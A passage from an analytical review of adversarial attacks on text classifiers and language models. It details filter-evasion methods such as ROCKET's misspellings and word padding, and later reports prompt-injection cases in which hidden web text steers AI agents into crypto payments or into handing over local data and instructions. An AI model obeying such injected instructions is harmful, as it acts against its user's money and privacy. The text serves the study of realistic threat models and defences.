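| No answer | – | 19.1% |

Most of the papers describe attacks that need a number of queries in a range where hardly any system sets its limit. Companies tend to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number. The attacks could still be used where there is no limit. TextFooler's attack on short film reviews, with 166 queries per review, would fit within the limits of between 24% and 29% of these systems. Its attack on fake news, with 4,403 queries per article, would fit within the limits of between 17% and 24%.

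The respondents worked in health care, car manufacturing, finance and many other fields, so probably few of their systems were spam filters or moderation tools. We also can't tell from the query limit whether a system shows its confidence. Still, the survey broadly supports a moderate version of the criticism. Grosse and colleagues conclude that every type of attack they studied is possible somewhere, and that researchers often assume more access than attackers usually get.

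Some commercial services do give out scores, as Li, Ji and colleagues found when they tested TextBugger. In the 2026 text-message study, Spam Hunter returns a whole number from 0 to 10 and OOPSpam one from 0 to 6. A spammer who knows that a website relies on one of these services could open an account with it and practise there. The scores are coarse, so changing a single word may not change them, and both services limit how fast anyone can submit texts, which the researchers ran into. Even so, score-based access is a realistic assumption for such services.

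An attacker with no access to a company's model can still practise on a substitute. Alecci and colleagues began studying this method after they tried to test large technology companies' models and didn't know what data to train the substitute on. Attackers don't know what examples the company used, what proportion of them were hateful or spam, or what type of model it trained. Most experiments avoid this problem by giving the attacker and the victim the same dataset. When Alecci and colleagues varied all three factors in about 13,000 tests on pictures, each mismatch made the attacks noticeably less effective, while simple distortions of the picture worked well. They expect similar trouble with text, because researchers have compiled hate speech datasets in such different ways that a model trained on one often does badly on another.

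### Why a query count is a poor measure of cost

A 2021 contest gives reason to doubt that a low number of queries is a sign of a low-effort attack, which is how many attack papers treat it. The organisers gave contestants ten phishing web pages and seven detectors, each of which returned a probability that a page was phishing. Contestants had to change the pages' code so that the pages looked the same on screen but every detector gave them a probability below 0.1. Four teams succeeded on all ten pages, and the organisers ranked them by the number of queries they had used.

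Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the contest records. The winners needed 320 queries, about 97% fewer than the 9,982 used by the team in fourth place. Query counts are the usual measure of an attack's efficiency, but they leave out labour. The winners were two security researchers who took all 42 days of the contest and relied on a detailed knowledge of how web pages work. The third-placed contestant worked alone and finished in 12 days with 608 queries. The fourth-placed team seems to have automated most of its work. For a criminal who pays for labour and can query freely, that team's attack may well have been the cheapest.

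The winners spent some of the 42 days waiting because they were watching the leader board and saving queries to win, reasons a criminal would not have. But if an email provider closes an account after ten suspicious messages, the attacker runs out of queries first. Evtimov and colleagues found that even attackers with complete knowledge of a deployed system seldom succeeded at the first attempt, so a limit on attempts also hinders well-informed attackers. A useful estimate of the effort and risk of an attack has to include the attacker's time, skill and chance of losing the account, but few of the text-attack papers report anything except queries and the number of changed words.

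### Whether anyone uses the academic methods

To find out what real attackers do, Apruzzese and colleagues looked through the records of a company that detects phishing pages by their appearance. In July 2022 its system analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain, meaning a human analyst had to check them. Two of the researchers went through about half of these until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples.

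Simple tricks could explain all 100 pages. The attackers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped it on 20. Sixteen pages left out the company's name. A few disguised the words around the login box, for instance by writing "Passwrd". Phishers have used some of these methods for decades to confuse software that reads text from images.

Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't prove how anyone made these pages, because an image distorted by guesswork may look much like one distorted by calculation. The sample also contains only pages about which the detector was unsure, so it would not include a page that fooled the detector completely. The search was therefore most likely to miss attackers who had used a powerful method successfully. The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common and that they work, but weaker evidence that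 nobody uses anything else.

Surveys have the same difficulty. In Grosse and colleagues' earlier survey, 17.3% of the practitioners said that somebody had got around one of their AI systems. Only five of them described an attack on the machine learning itself, and three of those attacks involved misleading a finished model. Two of the three concerned self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had done it on purpose. The third involved people flooding a recruitment system to improve their chances of finding a job. Many other answers were too vague to classify. Companies can also report only the attacks they notice, and interviews with 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) suggested that most lacked the means to detect or respond to attacks on their models.

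The criticism in the title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* applies to some text attacks more than others. TextFooler, for example, uses trial and error instead of gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that a malware attacker without gradients could follow much the same procedure as a gradient attack by making random changes, keeping the best and repeating. The moderation evaders in the 2022 survey did something like this by hand. Unlike the academic attacker, they had no score to guide them from one attempt to the next, and they could change the text in any way their readers would tolerate.

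Researchers in neighbouring fields still make the original complaint. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that attackers can't see the gradients of a system that detects intruders in a computer network, and that the system's owners don't let outsiders query it. It argues that the most practical attacks are changes made without any knowledge of the model, and that the drawbacks of most defences against gradient attacks outweigh their benefits in this setting.

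In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) quantify that judgment with a break-even calculation like the one for the defended image classifier. If a normal model is 95% accurate, attacks make up 1% of its inputs and always fool it, and all errors are equally harmful, then a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. It can therefore lose less than one percentage point of accuracy, and training it can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. Raff and colleagues advise most companies against training one.

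Spam is the case where attacks are common. If spammers had altered 20% of incoming email to get past the filter, then by the same calculation a loss of 19 percentage points would be acceptable. No email provider would accept that, because blocking a legitimate message does more harm than letting spam through. Dalvi and colleagues set the penalty for blocking a legitimate message at 10, 100 or 1,000 times the penalty for letting spam through. A robust filter that blocked more legitimate email would fail by that measure, however many attacks it stopped. Lowd and Meek recommended frequent retraining, which avoids most of this loss and works whether the spammer found the words by calculation or by guessing.

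## The 2022 proposal to rebuild the research around real attackers

The owner of a spam filter can retrain it often because spammers' latest messages keep arriving. Most academic researchers never see such messages, but in October 2022 Chen and colleagues proposed a way to bring academic experiments closer to real attacks, with new tasks, a new order of priorities and a simple attack for others to compare against. They presented it that December at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. The proposal has much in common with the 2018 critique by Gilmer and colleagues and with the older research on spam, but it doesn't cite Gilmer and colleagues, Dalvi and colleagues, or Lowd and Meek.

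Researchers can use adversarial texts to test, explain or train models, or to reveal security problems. Chen and colleagues complain that researchers had mixed these four uses, although each calls for a different experiment. Their proposal covers only security.

### Four faults and a new order of priorities

Besides the choice of tasks, Chen and colleagues find four faults in work that claims to be about security.

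1. Most attacks search for a good change with the help of confidence scores or gradients. Someone trying to get past a hate-speech filter sees only whether the post went up, so experiments should offer only verdicts.
2. Researchers limit the attack to texts that stay similar to the original or read fluently. The attacker only has to get past the filter and convey the malicious message.
3. Attacks that substitute words or rephrase sentences need hundreds of queries per text, which makes them unlikely in practice.
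4. Many attacks assume an expert with a synonym database or a language model. In reality anyone can be an attacker, and people who post hate speech try simple tricks without any technical knowledge.

Chen and colleagues therefore give priority to fooling the filter, preserving the malicious meaning, and limiting queries and computation. They use the attack success rate to measure how well an attack fools the filter, and ask human readers whether it preserves the meaning. They treat small changes and writing quality as secondary.

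Chen and colleagues use one list of priorities for every task, but this order suits people who post abuse better than writers of fake reviews, who need shoppers to believe them. The first fault also applies less widely than they suggest, because some commercial services return scores.

### What Advbench contains

To replace the film reviews, Chen and colleagues collected ten existing datasets for five security tasks and released them as Advbench. (AdvBench, a 2023 collection of harmful requests for testing chatbots, is unrelated.)

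| Task | Dataset | What the filter should catch | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | LUN | Satire, hoaxes and propaganda | 499 |
| | SATNews | Satirical news | 647 |
| Disinformation | Amazon-LB | Unverified reviews of beauty products | 100 |
| | CGFake | Computer-generated reviews | 67 |
| Toxic language | HSOL | Hateful or offensive tweets | 14 |
| | Jigsaw2018 | Toxic comments on Wikipedia | 58 |
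| Spam | Enron | Spam email | 312 |
| | SpamAssassin | Spam email | 309 |
| Sensitive information | EDENCE | Sensitive passages in company emails | 22 |
| | FAS | Emails about a financial accounting standard | 29 |

The toxic-language and spam data match their tasks well, but the misinformation data are a poor fit. The satire in SATNews comes from 14 websites that openly say they publish it, and LUN includes articles from *The Onion*. A satirist wants readers to get the joke and has no filter to evade. LUN also contains hoaxes and propaganda, but Chen and colleagues merged them with the satire, so the results don't show how well an attack works on each type.

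Similarly, a classifier trained on Amazon-LB doesn't exactly learn to recognise fake reviews, because an honest customer can also write an unverified review. For the sensitive emails, the implied attacker is an employee who wants to leak company secrets past a filter. Such employees exist, but they may have easier options, such as photographing the screen.

Even so, each of these filters has a more obvious use than a classifier that labels film reviews, and one can at least imagine someone trying to evade it. Advbench addresses the complaint about irrelevant tasks, though much better for abuse and spam than for false news.

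### How ROCKET alters a text

Chen and colleagues also wrote their own attack, ROCKET, to imitate what ordinary users do. They drew its rules from real posts, practitioners' experience, research papers, reports on competitions and their own intuition. They kept only rules that were common, quick and easy to apply.

Five of the six rules alter a word. The attacker can insert a space ("foo lish"), insert an irrelevant character ("foo^lish"), delete a character ("foolih"), swap two neighbouring characters ("fooilsh") or substitute a character ("foo1ish"). The sixth rule adds distracting words before or after the message. To choose these words, Chen and colleagues counted which words were relatively common in texts with the attacker's target label, then picked ones that wouldn't disturb the message. They chose "reuters" for news, "up" for reviews, "peace" for toxic posts, the symbol ">" for spam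 and "any" for sensitive emails.

The attack then proceeds as follows.

1. Add the distracting words.
2. List the words of the message, leaving out very common ones such as "the".
3. Pick a small batch from the list at random, four words at a time for toxic posts.
4. Apply randomly chosen rules to those words and query the filter.
5. Stop if the verdict changes. Otherwise keep trying up to a set limit, then move on to another batch.

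The evidence that real users behave this way consists of five Chinese social media posts, with no figures on how common such posts are. The posts do show both tricks. One advertises pornography and ends with words about dental health and swollen gums. Several replace a character with one that looks or sounds similar, which a reader can decode easily. ROCKET makes its substitutions at random, so they are cruder than those in the posts.

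Adding distracting words is also an old idea. Spammers were using it by 2004 in the good-word attack, and this version just repeats a single word many times.

### Success rates and queries

Chen and colleagues trained a separate BERT-base classifier on each dataset and compared ROCKET with five older attacks. Four substitute words: TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and the PSO attack of Zang and colleagues. The fifth, DeepWordBug (2018), alters characters inside words, and Chen and colleagues ran it at a low and a high strength. Every attack had access only to the classifier's predicted labels, which handicapped the older ones because they normally use confidence scores to decide where to make changes.

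| Dataset | ROCKET: success | Queries | Best older attack | Success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUN | 7.2% | 300 | BERT-Attack | 7.0% | 3,967 |
| SATNews | 4.4% | 324 | BERT-Attack | 30.6% | 5,102 |
| Amazon-LB | 38.7% | 219 | BERT-Attack | 43.0% | 1,625 |
| CGFake | 97.2% | 37 | BERT-Attack | 94.6% | 401 |
| HSOL | 72.4% | 19 | DeepWordBug | 85.4% | 22 |
| Jigsaw2018 | 64.2% | 79 | DeepWordBug | 57.6% | 46 |
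| Enron | 6.5% | 57 | BERT-Attack | 1.4% | 2,955 |
| SpamAssassin | 1.1% | 60 | BERT-Attack | 2.2% | 4,336 |
| EDENCE | 84.5% | 21 | BERT-Attack | 90.3% | 141 |
| FAS | 82.0% | 53 | BERT-Attack | 92.4% | 306 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that ROCKET is superior overall. It has the highest success rate on only four of the ten datasets, while BERT-Attack has the highest on five, so the case for ROCKET depends on the other two priorities.

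ROCKET needed fewer queries than any of the four word-substitution attacks on every dataset, and between about 6 and 72 times fewer than BERT-Attack. Its advantage over DeepWordBug was much smaller, and DeepWordBug needed fewer queries on four datasets. ROCKET still needed between 200 and 330 queries per text on three datasets, a number Chen and colleagues had called unrealistic in other people's attacks.

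The counts also exclude some of the work of tuning the attack. Chen and colleagues chose the distracting words and the number of copies partly by how well the attack performed. An outsider would have to guess those settings or find them by querying the real filter.

The best argument for ROCKET is validity, or how well its altered texts keep their malicious meaning. Chen and colleagues tested this only for the reviews and the toxic posts. Three annotators rated how much of the malicious meaning survived, from 0 (none) to 2 (all), using 100 pairs of original and altered texts for each attack and task. ROCKET scored 1.78 on the reviews and 1.98 on the toxic posts, while BERT-Attack scored 0.45 and 0.35. BERT-Attack's narrow lead on Amazon-LB therefore comes largely from texts that no longer do what the attacker wanted.

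A rough correction is to multiply the success rate by the share of the maximum validity score:

$$\text{adjusted success} = \text{success rate} \times \frac{\text{validity}}{2}$$

On Amazon-LB, this correction gives about 34% for ROCKET and 10% for BERT-Attack. ROCKET then comes first on all four datasets in the two tasks with human ratings. The correction is approximate because each validity score combines two datasets. BERT-Attack's lead on the sensitive emails might also shrink, but nobody rated those texts.

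The validity scores for reviews don't measure whether a shopper would believe the review. Chen and colleagues define a review's meaning as preserved if it is still an inauthentic or untrue comment. A fake review full of misspellings is still fake, which may be why DeepWordBug got a perfect 2.00.

The attacks did worst on spam, where the evidence of real attackers is strongest. No attack got more than 6.5% of the spam past the filter on either dataset. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the lack of confidence scores and to distinctive features in the data, which let the classifiers reach over 99% accuracy. In the Enron data, the legitimate emails come from a few employees of one company and the spam comes from elsewhere. A classifier can probably do well there by recognising emails about the company's business. Adding misspellings and 40 copies of ">" doesn't make spam resemble those emails,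 but a filter that serves millions of unrelated people couldn't rely on that difference.

### Fourteen words of abuse and 180 copies of "peace"

ROCKET's attack on the toxic tweets in HSOL is the clearest example of an attack that does well under the new priorities. The tweets average about 14 words, and ROCKET adds "peace" 180 times to the end of each one, so more than nine-tenths of the altered tweet is padding.

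| Attack | Success on HSOL | Queries | Validity, toxic posts (0–2) | Adjusted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 19 | 1.98 | 72% |
| DeepWordBug, high strength | 85.4% | 22 | 1.03 | 44% |
| DeepWordBug, low strength | 56.4% | 21 | 1.45 | 41% |
| PSO | 66.9% | 233 | 0.69 | 23% |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 139 | 0.35 | 10% |
| PWWS | 9.9% | 107 | 0.94 | 5% |
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78 | 0.87 | 5% |

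This attack clearly succeeds by the standard Chen and colleagues set, because the insult is almost unchanged and the filter misses it. DeepWordBug at high strength evades the filter more often, but it damages so many words in a short post that readers lose much of the meaning.

ROCKET's edit distances suggest that most of its effect came from the padding, although Chen and colleagues never tested the padding separately from the misspellings. Edit distance is the number of single characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. ROCKET's average on HSOL was 1,083. The word "peace" and a space make six characters, so 180 copies account for 1,080 of those edits, leaving about three for all the other rules together.

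The padding also distorted perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Low values usually indicate fluent writing. On HSOL, ROCKET lowered perplexity by 98%. Chen and colleagues were surprised and suggested that language models had learned from informal text that resembles ROCKET's output. A simpler explanation is that after a few dozen copies of "peace", the next one is very easy to predict. On reviews, where ROCKET adds only 11 words, perplexity went up.

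Probably no one would attack a real filter this way on Twitter, where the posts come from, because ordinary users could write at most 280 characters at the time and the padding alone takes 1,080. On a site without such a limit, other users would still understand the insult, but a program could easily detect a post that repeats one word 180 times. The platform could reduce repeated words to a single copy before classifying the post.

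ROCKET replaces one unrealistic assumption with another. The word-substitution papers restricted the attacker too much by requiring the altered text to stay similar to the original, while ROCKET imposes hardly any restrictions and leaves out some that a real platform would impose. The example Chen and colleagues give in their introduction, which puts a space inside a swear word and adds "peace" three times at the end, is much more plausible than the version they tested.

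### The defence test

Chen and colleagues also ran the successful altered texts through a defence that Mozes and colleagues published in 2021. It replaces rare words, which synonym attacks tend to introduce, with more frequent ones. On HSOL, the defence restored the correct label for 88% of PWWS's texts and 85% of TextFooler's, but for only 13% of ROCKET's and at most 6% of DeepWordBug's.

They report that the two character-altering attacks did consistently better against the defence than the word-substitution attacks. This holds on most of the datasets they tested, but not on CGFake, where the defence restored 0.1% of BERT-Attack's texts and 0.3% of ROCKET's. On that dataset it also detected DeepWordBug's texts more often than those of three of the word-substitution attacks.

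The general result is not surprising, because a defence built to catch unusual synonyms does little against a stray space or a common word such as "peace". The test supports the complaint that researchers had been defending against the wrong attacks, but it doesn't show that ROCKET is hard to stop. Chen and colleagues tried neither a spelling checker nor a filter retrained on padded posts, and Lowd and Meek's spam filters had largely recovered after one round of such retraining.

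Chen and colleagues also did not test a filter in public use. They used a single type of classifier throughout, explaining that ten datasets had exhausted their computing resources. Their experiments therefore cover less than the proposal asks for. The attacker gets realistic feedback but faces one fixed model, with no posting limits, account checks or people responding to the attack.

### Misinformation detectors and limited queries

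Later researchers took up parts of the proposal, especially in work on detecting misinformation. *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2024) introduced BODEGA, a benchmark that covers heavily partisan news, propaganda, fact-checking and rumours. One of its two scenarios counts only attacks that get unreliable content accepted as reliable, which is what a propagandist would want.

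BODEGA keeps several of the assumptions that Chen and colleagues criticised. The attacker sees confidence scores, knows the general design of the classifier and has its training data. Przybyła and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues on the need for query limits, but set none because services differ so much. Instead, they record how many queries each attack makes. They admit that platforms reveal almost nothing about their filters and don't allow unlimited attempts.

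They also reward small changes. An attack that fails to change the label scores 0. One that succeeds scores

$$\text{semantic similarity} \times \left(1 - \frac{d}{\max(|a|, |b|)}\right)$$

where $d$ is the edit distance and $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths of the two texts in characters. Suppose that ROCKET adds its 1,080 characters to an 80-character insult. The second factor is then 1 − 1,080/1,160, or about 0.07, so the attack gets almost no credit even if every reader understands the insult. Chen and colleagues would rate the same attack as nearly perfect.

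The BODEGA rule is easier to defend for misinformation, since a reader has to believe the text. In one example, BERT-Attack tried 26 versions of a sentence about "the hysteria of the left" and found that changing "Despite" to "Given" was enough to make the classifier miss the propaganda. But high-scoring attacks don't always preserve the meaning. Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 highest-scoring attacks for each task and judged that 17.5% had changed the meaning too much, including one that turned a claim about a 1986 film into a claim about a 1987 film.

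A second paper, *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024), applied a query limit to the same tasks. It estimated that social networks let a user post between 10 and 100 times a day, and it set the limit at 50 queries per text. Its attack, TREPAT, asks a language model to rephrase a passage, breaks the result into small edits, such as changing "rise of" to "surge in", and tries combinations of them.

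The limit changed the ranking of the attacks. With unlimited queries, BERT-Attack had changed the label on 90% of the partisan news articles, averaged over four classifiers. With 50 queries it failed on every article, because it uses one query per word to find the important words and the articles average 709 words. With the same limit, the simpler of two versions of TREPAT succeeded on 30% of the articles against a BERT classifier. These results strongly support Chen and colleagues' third complaint, since a ranking that ignores the number of queries does little to show which attack a real user could carry out.

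Two linguists compared TREPAT's texts with those of the best competing attack. When they chose a winner for meaning, they preferred TREPAT's text in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. These judgments are relative, so they don't measure how many of the texts were valid. The language models also tended to replace crude or toxic wording with euphemisms, which would be a serious drawback for someone posting abuse.

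TREPAT still uses confidence scores. Przybyła and colleagues kept this assumption deliberately, so that the owners of filters could use the method but attackers could not, a reason the critics had not considered. They also rule out experiments on live platforms because these could spread misinformation and would be illegal in most countries. Some of the difference between experiments and real attacks therefore comes from choices about what is safe to publish, and better threat models won't remove it.

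*CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues, 2025) gives its attacker access closer to what Chen and colleagues had asked for. The attacker sees only a true-or-false verdict and can make ten queries. The attack targets four systems that look up evidence for a claim, including two open to the public, ClaimBuster and a model from the search company Perplexity. One language model rewrites the claim, and a second revises the instructions after each failure. Automatic checks reject any rewrite that changes the meaning or reads badly.

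CAMOUFLAGE succeeded on 97% of the claims that ClaimBuster had originally judged correctly. Its success rate was 40% and 30% against two academic systems and 20% against Perplexity. The ClaimBuster figure is inflated because Bethany and colleagues counted an answer of "not enough information" as an error. Without ClaimBuster, the average success rate falls from 47% to 30%. Older attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time against the other three systems, but Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair, because those attacks had to be developed on a substitute model.

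The rewritten claims were 28% to 54% longer than the originals, harder to read, and more likely to contain words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". Adding "reportedly" to a false claim can make it true, or at least harder to call false, so some of the verdicts counted as successes may have been reasonable. When Bethany and colleagues had a language model simplify each claim before the check, CAMOUFLAGE's success rate fell by 40% to 65%, though they didn't let the attack adapt to this defence.

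### Reusing Advbench without any queries

*Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) uses eight of the ten Advbench datasets, leaving out the two on misinformation. It gives the attacker a single attempt, with no access to the target model beforehand.

Q-FAKER keeps the first half of a text and has the language model GPT-2 write a new second half. A small classifier attached to GPT-2 steers each word towards the wrong label. Na and colleagues trained this classifier on the other dataset for the same task, to avoid giving the attacker the filter's own data. To attack the SpamAssassin filter, for example, they trained it on the Enron emails.

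The attack succeeded on 55% and 43% of the sensitive emails, but on only 5% and 0.7% of the spam. Na and colleagues limited the older attacks to ten queries each. Under that limit, BERT-Attack succeeded on 0.9% of the EDENCE emails. Chen and colleagues had measured a success rate of 90.3% when BERT-Attack could make about 141 queries per text.

Replacing half of a message can remove the information the attacker wants to send. One email in the data says that two people "were part of enrons office of the chairman", which Q-FAKER changes to "were part of the same enrons group". If their position was the sensitive detail, the rewritten email no longer leaks it, and the filter is right to let it through. Human readers gave a sample of these emails an average of 3.84 out of 5 for preserving meaning, which is fair but leaves room for such losses. A spammer would have the same problem if the link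 came in the second half of the message.

### How far common practice changed

The four later papers differ in which of the faults they correct.

| Attack or benchmark | Tasks | What the attacker sees | Queries per text | Requirement on the altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCKET (2022) | Five security tasks | Verdicts | 19 to 324 on average | Meaning |
| BODEGA (2024) | Misinformation | Confidence scores | No limit | Meaning and a small change |
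| TREPAT (2024) | Misinformation | Confidence scores | 50 | Meaning and a small change |
| CAMOUFLAGE (2025) | Fact-checking | Verdicts | 10 | Meaning and fluency |
| Q-FAKER (2025) | Four security tasks | Nothing | 0 | First half stays the same |

All four papers chose tasks with a plausible attacker and at least count queries. None followed the advice to study methods that need no expertise. TREPAT, CAMOUFLAGE and Q-FAKER rely on language models, but this requirement was less demanding by 2025 than in 2022 because an ordinary user could ask a chatbot to rephrase a post. None of the four tested ROCKET, even though Chen and colleagues had offered it as a baseline and it would have been an obvious comparison under a tight query limit.

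Other papers kept the old definition, which required the attacker's change to be imperceptible. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, a paper on defences from May 2023, assumes this, though it came out only months after the proposal and the work may have begun earlier. In June 2023 *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* called imperceptibility "necessary" for an adversarial attack. In February 2024 *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* still limited the distance from the original text as a proxy for imperceptibility. Dyrmishi and colleagues cited Chen and colleagues but asked for more attention, not less, to how natural a text looks.

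These papers suggest that the proposal had more influence on researchers who already worked on moderation and misinformation than on those who studied the robustness of classifiers in general, though they are too few to show what share of the field changed its methods. Chen and colleagues had exempted work with other purposes, so robustness researchers could reasonably ignore much of the proposal. But if their work had other purposes, they had no need to say that an attacker requires changes nobody notices.

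## Whether attacks on chatbots have a real attacker behind them

By 2025 some researchers were using language models to write attacks on classifiers, and many others were attacking the language models themselves. Two of these newer attacks are clearly relevant to security. In a jailbreak, a user writes an input that gets a chatbot to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party puts instructions in material that a language model reads, so that the model acts against its user.

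The five questions that exposed problems with the film-review attacks also apply to attacks on chatbots: whether anyone wants the outcome, whether an outsider can reach the system, whether real attackers face the limits the researchers set, whether there is an easier route, and whether success does harm.

### The malicious user and the malicious third party

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two attackers. A malicious user talks to the chatbot directly and tries to get something the developer has forbidden, such as instructions for building a bomb. A malicious third party targets someone else's conversation, for example by sending an honest user an email that tells the user's virtual assistant to pass on private correspondence.

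Malicious users write the prompt and read the answer themselves, so they have nobody to hide the attack from. There is also no original prompt for theirs to resemble. Gilmer and colleagues call this kind of input unconstrained, like that of a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone.

Chatbot software inserts markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Carlini and colleagues assume that attackers can write anything in their own messages but can't change the markers or the model's earlier replies. Real attackers face this one remaining limit too, because the product imposes it on every user.

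Carlini and colleagues note that the third party may face stricter limits, but don't spell them out. Some can be inferred from the situation. The user may open the same email, and would step in if they saw an instruction to forward private messages. The third party also doesn't know what the user will ask the assistant to do, and may never learn why an attempt failed.

The third party needs to hide the instructions only if a person might read them. A user who asks for a summary of an email may glance at the email too, but one who sends an AI agent, an assistant that carries out tasks by itself, to compare fifty websites probably won't open most of them. Even an attacker who needs to hide the instructions has no reason to keep the change small, since hidden text can be any length.

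### A rule that applies to every input

The older attacks needed an original text because it supplied the right answer, which is why Jin and colleagues required the altered text to stay similar to it. Refusal training makes that requirement unnecessary. In one common method, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answer they prefer, which for some requests is a refusal. The developer now has a rule about what the chatbot may produce, and the attacker's goal is to break it. Carlini and colleagues write the goal as finding any input $X$ for which

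$$\text{isToxic}(\text{Gen}(X)) = \text{true}$$

Here $\text{Gen}(X)$ is the model's reply and isToxic tests for forbidden content. The condition includes no original text or similarity score, so a prompt unlike any existing text counts just as much as one that differs from a harmless prompt by a comma.

In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain the change by comparing attacks on chatbots with attacks on images. Replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog isn't an interesting attack, because the right answer changes with the picture. Researchers therefore limited how much an attack could alter the picture, so that it still showed a cat. Attacks on chatbots don't need such a limit, because a chatbot should never produce harmful text, whatever the prompt.

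Under this rule, nobody has to check whether the input kept its meaning, which was the problem that invalidated many word-substitution attacks. The difficulty is now deciding whether the reply is harmful. The rule also needs at least one exception. If a user pastes in a harmful passage and asks the chatbot to repeat it, the reply will contain harmful text that the user already had. Rando and colleagues point out that this reveals no meaningful new weakness.

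Prompt injection breaks a similar rule, one set by the user's wishes. An email assistant shouldn't send messages its user never asked for, even if a web page or an incoming email contains instructions to send them.

### What a malicious user gains

Attacks on chatbots have real attackers behind them, since users were trying to get round refusals before most of the research began. These users also have good access, because a public chatbot answers almost anyone and its full-text replies let them see how close each attempt came. A spammer who gets only a verdict from a filter, or no verdict, learns much less.

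It is harder to say what they gain. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that a spammer alters a message only if the cost is lower than the benefit. The same reasoning works for a jailbreak, except that the benefit has to be measured against the attacker's other options:

$$W < U_{\text{chatbot}} - U_{\text{elsewhere}}$$

$W$ is the effort of the jailbreak, $U_{\text{chatbot}}$ is the value of the chatbot's answer to the attacker, and $U_{\text{elsewhere}}$ is the value of the best answer they could get elsewhere. If a search engine finds equally good instructions, $U_{\text{chatbot}} - U_{\text{elsewhere}}$ is close to zero, so the jailbreak gains the attacker almost nothing, even though it still breaks the developer's rule.

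This doubt is serious for harmful requests whose answers are easy to find, but it weakens as models improve. A chatbot offers little more than a search if it repeats what it has read online, but a good deal more if it can adapt the instructions to a beginner's equipment and correct the beginner's mistakes. The doubt is also weaker when the attacker wants new text instead of information, because a fraudster who needs a thousand letters, each written for its recipient, can't find them on a website.

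Rando and colleagues mention two other routes that may be easier than a jailbreak. A user can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions and combine the answers, so no single reply has to break the rule. Or, if a developer has published a model's parameters, the attacker can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Researchers never bothered with retraining attacks on image classifiers, because retraining can obviously make a classifier worse. But someone who wants a forbidden answer doesn't mind damaging the model's other abilities, as long as the answer is useful. A jailbreak of a commercial chatbot therefore matters most for tasks that the best downloadable models do badly.

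Outsiders can't easily tell how many people jailbreak chatbots for serious criminal purposes, because the companies that run the chatbots hold the conversations. Success rates from a laboratory don't show who else is attempting jailbreaks. Outsiders' limited view of such misuse is not a reason to think it is rare.

Some of the research is open to the complaint that Chen and colleagues made about film reviews. Carlini and colleagues tried to make models produce toxic words, mainly because a program can check replies against a list. They call this definition of toxicity "extremely simplistic", and an attacker doesn't need a chatbot to obtain swear words.

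But Carlini and colleagues said they wanted to measure worst-case behaviour. They mostly had no particular practical adversary in mind, though they expected their attacks to work for both malicious users and third parties. They also had a better reason to care about the worst case than researchers working with film reviews did. Some researchers believe that sufficiently advanced language models could threaten humanity's existence. If they are right, an attack that made such a model act against its training even once could be devastating.

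### Prompt injections outside the laboratory

There is public evidence that people have tried prompt injection for gain. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports that Zscaler, a security company, found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In an indirect prompt injection, the instructions reach the model through material it fetches instead of through the user's message.

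Most of the five questions have clear answers for these websites. The attacker wants money. Any agent that browses the web can come across the page, and the attacker can write whatever they like on it. A payment to the attacker is harmful in itself.

Whether attackers have easier routes is less settled, because criminals can also cheat people directly, as phishers do. But an agent is an attractive target in some ways, because it may already have permission to spend its user's money and doesn't respond to warning signs as a person would. An attack can also be worthwhile at a low success rate. Evtimov and colleagues recommended that a system stop responding after several suspicious inputs, but an attacker who plants malicious text on a web page gets a new chance with each agent that visits, and those agents may belong to thousands of unconnected people.

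A hidden instruction on a website is evidence that someone tried to attack a chatbot, but only a payment would show that the attack worked. Even so, the instruction is stronger evidence of a real attacker than anything in the word-substitution papers.

Some criminals seem to expect the method to make money. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that they were developing tools for attacking AI agents this way. Such tools let people without much skill carry out an attack, and can produce many versions of it. Konstantin Berlin of Sophos had doubted that criminals could easily build such a tool for adversarial examples. Prompt injections are instructions in ordinary language, which are easier to vary than a set of carefully chosen synonyms.

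The third party need not be a criminal. Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese cloud provider, had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for data from the user's machine and for the agent's operating instructions. The company described this as part of its measures against abuse and said it would stop, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). A company that suspects an agent of misusing its service understandably wants to know who is behind it, but the user's agent is still receiving a stranger's instructions to hand over local data, a case that a threat model limited to thieves would leave out.

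Demonstrations by researchers show that an attacker could succeed against products people use, but not that one has. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days in July 2026. The targets included Claude for Chrome, an agent that works inside a web browser, and one attack relied on poisoning an agent's memory. TextBugger's attacks on commercial sentiment services provided the same kind of evidence. The difference is that some third parties demonstrably want what a successful prompt injection would give them.

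### What happened to Binance's AI tool

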